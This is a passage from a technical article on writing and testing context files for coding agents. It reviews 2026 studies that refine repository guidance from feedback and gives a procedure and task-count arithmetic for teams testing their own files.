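Claude Code strips such comments before loading the file, but Anthropic describes this only for CLAUDE.md, so a team that relies on AGENTS.md should check what its harness does. A team can also add `owner` and `reviewed` fields to the header of a rule file in `.claude/rules/`. The harness acts only on the header's `paths` field and removes the whole header before loading the rule, so the extra fields don't use any context. Claude Code already records when it last wrote each of the notes that the model keeps for itself, so that both the user and the model can tell how current they are.

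A label that marks a line as inferred should stay in the text that the model receives. If the label is in a hidden comment, the agent receives the guess as a plain instruction. It is also better to word an unconfirmed line as a description than as a command, though an agent may still act on it.

Researchers have tested one of these four marks, the reason, with mixed results. In Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, adding a reason made no significant difference with Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points with Sonnet 5, and raised it by 14 with gpt-oss-120b. The reason they used, "our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions", is an unusual thing to tell an agent, and a more ordinary one might have had a different effect. In Chakrabarti's small pruning test, an agent pruned the files with better results when it could see the reasons for instructions, which suggests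 a separate benefit.

Neither experiment tested owners, dates or labels for inferred lines, and only reasoning supports adding them. A team that uses Sonnet 5 and worries about the drop in compliance could put the reason for a rule in a hidden comment, next to the owner and date. People would still know why the rule exists, but the agent would lose information that might help it recognise an exception.

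## Testing and correcting a draft before relying on it

Reviewers can find false and redundant lines in a draft, but they can't tell by reading it whether it helps an agent work better. An init command stops after the first draft, while in several methods from 2026, a model writes guidance about a repository, attempts tasks with it, and revises the guidance based on what went wrong.

### Probe-and-refine

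Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, start from a machine-made summary that they call a static knowledge base. A program extracts the repository's main modules, entry points and imports, and a model adds general advice such as "reproduce the failure before editing". The method then looks for gaps with probes, which are small bug-fix tasks that the model invents from the codebase. Each round has four steps:

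1. The model invents ten probes in different parts of the repository.
2. For each probe, it writes a patch in a single answer, with the current guidance in its prompt.
3. It judges each patch against the behaviour it expected and proposes edits to the guidance where the patch falls short.
4. It proposes further edits based on all ten results. A program merges the proposals, applies at most five, and trims the text to 3,000 characters.

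The loop ends after five rounds, or earlier if the text stays the same for two rounds or the model has no new probes. Seven of the 12 repositories went through all five rounds, so the text usually hadn't settled when the loop ended. On average, a repository takes about 100 model calls, with roughly 800,000 input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

In this loop, the model itself judges whether its patch failed. It has no tools at this stage, so it can't run code or look up a path, and no test measures whether an edit helped. In the published example for the web framework Django, the refined text refers agents to `django/core/tests/test_checks.py`. Django keeps its tests in a top-level `tests` folder, so the model probably invented that path.

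The guidance still helped. Shepard and Albrecht ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times under each of three conditions, with a limit of 200 steps per task. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, wrote the guidance and did the tasks.

| Guidance | Tasks solved | Tasks with a patch that could be scored | Share of scored patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 41.7% | 61.0% |
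| Static knowledge base | 28.3% | 50.6% | 56.0% |
| Refined | 33.0% | 56.2% | 58.6% |

Refined guidance beat both alternatives with p < 0.001 when the researchers pooled all 6,000 runs. It also came first in each of the four trials, though in one it led static guidance by only two tasks. Shepard and Albrecht report a significant difference between refined and static guidance in every trial, but that can't be right, because a two-task lead is never significant in the paired test they used. The trials reran the agent but not the tuning that produced each repository's single refined file, so it is unknown whether a second tuning run would produce an equally good one.

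The gain came from producing more patches that could be scored. Without guidance, the agent more often ended with a patch that was malformed, didn't apply or crashed the tests. With the refined guidance, the agent used 56% more prompt tokens than with none and solved 29% more tasks, so it used about a fifth more prompt tokens per solved task. The agent also needed enough steps to benefit from the refined guidance. In a single trial with a limit of 50 steps, it solved 23.4% of tasks with the refined guidance and 29.8% with the static version.

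None of the test tasks served as probes, but information about their fixes could still have leaked into the guidance. The guidance for each project came from one commit, while the tasks come from many points in the project's history. If that commit is later than a task, the code the model summarised already contained the fix. The model may also have seen the benchmark in training, and Shepard and Albrecht can't rule out that the guidance helps the model recall solutions.

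A file tuned for one model can make another perform worse. NVIDIA's Nemotron, which is similar in size to Qwen, solved 28.4% of tasks without guidance, 27.0% with guidance tuned on itself, and 13.2% with guidance tuned on Qwen. It often responded to Qwen's detailed instructions by describing what it would do instead of running commands. These results come from single trials with one pair of small models, but they suggest a risk for projects where several agents share one AGENTS.md.

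### Knowledge gathered for one issue

In *Know Before Fix*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect information about the repository after the task arrives. One agent reads the issue and asks two questions about the code, such as how a certain function parses its input. Two others explore the repository separately, without changing it, and answer with file paths and function names. A fourth agent receives the questions and answers before starting the fix.

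On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate from 58.4% to 62.2% with GPT-5 mini and from 66.4% to 70.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The average cost per task rose from 2.4 to 5.4 cents with GPT-5 mini and from 5.5 to 7.3 cents with DeepSeek. With DeepSeek, 44 tasks went from failure to success and 22 went from success to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The result is slightly inflated because the researchers chose to use two questions after one and three questions had each given 69.0% on the same benchmark.

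Each answer helps with only one issue. A project could save the answers that keep coming up, but the researchers didn't test this, and most answers would fail the reviewer's check that a line applies to most tasks. For example, one successful answer located a faulty text split in Sphinx, a documentation tool, which wouldn't help anyone working on another part of the program.

Two results do apply to context files. First, a model's guess about what to do was less useful than facts about how the code works. When an agent wrote a proposed solution instead of answering questions, success fell to 66.0%, slightly below the rate with no preparation. Second, true statements can mislead an agent. Lin and colleagues found that the answers had misled the agent in five of the 22 new failures, although nine of the ten answers involved were factually supported. The answers had drawn its attention to related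 code that wasn't the part that needed fixing.

### Guidance learned from test results

Other methods run real tests to decide which text to keep. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) did this for three Kotlin projects, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They called the document a skill, but the harness loaded it before every task, like a context file. They made tasks by reverting merged pull requests and compared two programs that revise the document after reading records of the agent's runs. GEPA rewrites the text freely, while SkillOpt makes a limited number of edits and keeps them only if the score on separate tasks improves.

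On 69 tasks that neither GEPA nor SkillOpt had been given, the agent solved 43 with an empty document, 51 with GEPA's documents and 44 with SkillOpt's. On the researchers' main score, which also accounts for factors such as the size of the change, GEPA gained 4.9 points and SkillOpt 0.1. None of these gains was statistically significant. The six optimisation runs cost about $2,000 in total.

A maintainer of one project, koog, gave a more positive assessment than the score. GEPA's document covered the project's rules on platform-specific code, which agents often get wrong, and the maintainer would have accepted it as a draft to polish. But it left out the simplest way to define a tool in koog, and both documents contained general advice that an agent doesn't need. On two open issues, the agent finished in 6 to 8 minutes with either document and in 15 and 20 minutes without one.

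*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The agent attempts each practice task three times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model compares them and writes up to six lessons. The lessons stay only if they raise the success rate on 50 separate tasks by at least two percentage points. The average success rate rose from 63.9% to 78.9% across three models and four Python projects, with about 1,000 practice tasks in each project.

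Without the check on separate tasks, the same method reached only 64.9% and accumulated 4,446 lessons instead of 396. With Claude, the score ended 6.5 points below where it started. Lessons that help with one task can evidently hurt on others, which is a reason to test a correction before committing it. But the agent received only the lessons that seemed relevant to each task. In one project, putting all the lessons into a single document lowered the score by 11 points, so a context file might not do as well.

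One of these lessons also shows that a method can produce advice that fits the test tasks rather than the project. The lesson tells the agent to inspect the commit that introduced the bug and undo every change in it, and on its own it raised success by 10.3 points. The practice and test tasks both came from SWE-smith, which mostly creates bugs by breaking working code. Real bugs are seldom introduced by commits that contain nothing else.

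### Why these results differ from those for init drafts

Feedback explains part of the difference. Skills that agents write without trying them out tend to work badly, as init drafts do. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which covers many fields besides programming, three agents did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse with skills they had written beforehand than with none. Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, cited in *SoK* (2026), the loss from self-written skills was only 1.3 points. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found almost no change with self-written skills in finance tasks. The best evidence for feedback in coding is the comparison by Li and colleagues, because its conditions differed only in the check on separate tasks.

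But feedback can't be the only explanation, because Shepard and Albrecht's static text added 2.8 points without it. That text resembles an init draft, and the benchmark is closely related to SWE-bench Lite, where init drafts didn't help. The difference more likely comes from the agent. Shepard and Albrecht limited Qwen's context window to 16,000 tokens and cut off long command output, so it could read little of the code itself. A summary is more useful to an agent like that than to Claude Code.

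An earlier method, gskill, fits this pattern. According to Kozyrev and colleagues, its skills raised the success rate of GPT-5 mini in a reduced harness from 55% to 82% in one repository and from 24% to 93% in another. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 already solved 100% and 94.8% of the same tasks without a skill. Weak models don't fully explain the gains, since Li and colleagues had their largest gains with GPT-5.5 and Claude, though in a minimal harness.

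Of the 104 lines that probe-and-refine added, 47% describe how to work, such as reproducing an error before fixing it, and 23% require things like real test output. Only 30% concern the repository's structure, the main subject of many init drafts. The refined files were 63% longer than the static ones, and Shepard and Albrecht didn't test whether the extra length alone made a difference. None of these studies started from an init command's output, so we don't yet know whether feedback would fix an ordinary init draft.

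### Test results and team preferences

All these methods reward text that helps an agent pass tests, even if it doesn't match what the team wants. A new module can pass with either Requests or HTTPX, so the rule "Use HTTPX in new HTTP modules" doesn't raise the pass rate, and a program with a length limit may cut the rule to make room. Tests from old pull requests can even make code that uses Requests more likely to pass, if they replace that library's functions with stand-ins.

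A team that uses such a program should therefore put the rules that people have decided on into a part of the file that the program can't edit. Someone also has to review what the program adds. Kozyrev and colleagues recommend treating these additions like any other pull request, because they can sound authoritative while being outdated or too general.

### Running a test on one's own repository

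A team can compare how an agent performs in its repository with and without the file, or with the draft and the corrected version. The following procedure combines the methods of Khatri and of Kozyrev and colleagues with some precautions for context files.

1. Choose merged pull requests whose changes have tests. Revert each change in a copy of the current code, and drop the task if no test fails as a result.
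2. Describe the task from the original issue. The pull request's own description often gives away the solution.
3. Hide the relevant tests and the version history from the agent, and block access to the online repository.
4. Make two copies that differ only in the context file. For a test without any file, delete both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Keep personal instruction files the same throughout.
5. Run every task at least three times in each copy, with the same model, harness version and limits.
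6. Run the hidden tests, average the repeats for each task, and compare the two copies task by task. Record cost, time and tool calls too.
7. Ask someone who knows the team's conventions to read the patches without knowing which copy they came from.

The test tasks need to use the current code because the file describes the repository as it is now. Kozyrev and colleagues first set each task at its own point in the project's history, and the resulting document contained an instruction to work out which of "two distinct repository shapes" the agent was in, although these were the same repository at different dates. The final test must also use different tasks from those used to correct the file, or it will mostly show that the file suits those tasks.

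### How many tasks are enough

Few teams have enough tasks to detect a realistic change in the success rate. Khatri, whose own comparison found no effect on correctness, simulated how often a test of a given size would detect a real effect. A test with 17 tasks and three repeats would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time and a 15-point effect 13% of the time. A team needs about 120 to 200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

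In Khatri's figures, going from three repeats to ten raises the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. This seems to contradict his claim that more repeats barely help. More repeats are worth running when tasks are scarce, but they can't show whether the result holds for other kinds of task.

Kozyrev and colleagues paid an average of 84 cents per attempt. At that rate, running 120 to 200 tasks three times in each of two copies would cost about $600 to $1,000. Finding enough tasks is harder, because only 119 of the 660 pull requests they collected from koog were usable, and only 5 of 203 from another project. Most measured effects of context files are also well below 10 points. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, so detecting a 5-point effect would take about 480 to 800 tasks.

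Suppose a team tries 20 tasks once in each copy, and the outcome differs on ten of them. If the copy with the file does better on eight of those ten, the result could still be due to chance, because coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. It would have to do better on at least nine for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### What a small team can measure

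Effects on behaviour are often much larger than effects on success, so a few runs can be enough to see them. To test the HTTPX rule, a maintainer could ask the agent to write a client for a new partner, five times with the rule and five times without. A one-line script can check which library each new module imports. If all five modules written with the rule use HTTPX and none of the others do, a split that clean would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This result would show that agents follow the rule, but only the team can judge whether it is the right rule.

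Session logs also make it easy to count wasted test runs, such as those of the slow suite in Khatri's study. To compare cost and time, a team should use the medians of several runs of the same task.

Cost can also guide revisions. In *EnvOpt*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had one agent reorganise the material that another agent works with, for example by adding cheat sheets or a program that ranks files by relevance. It kept a change if the other agent's costs fell and its answers still seemed right. The process stopped if costs rose or success dropped on separate tasks with known solutions. Across five benchmarks, two of them based on single code repositories, costs fell by 48% on average, with similar or better success. A team could likewise revise its draft to lower costs and use its few good test tasks only to check that nothing breaks.

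For a team with its own conventions, the most useful measure is probably how often developers repeat the same corrections. They can keep a shared list of the corrections they type, such as "use HTTPX here", and compare the number per ten sessions before and after adding a rule. The count is rough, because the work changes from week to week and people forget to record some corrections. But it measures how often the agent departs from what people want, which hidden tests rarely do.

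The absence of recent corrections is not reason enough alone to delete a rule. The rule may be preventing the mistake, or no recent task may have called for the rule. In one of Chakrabarti's experiments, each round checked only some of the requirements, and he gave a similar warning to the models that maintained the instructions. To check whether a rule is still necessary, a maintainer can remove it from a copy of the file and run a task that depends on it.
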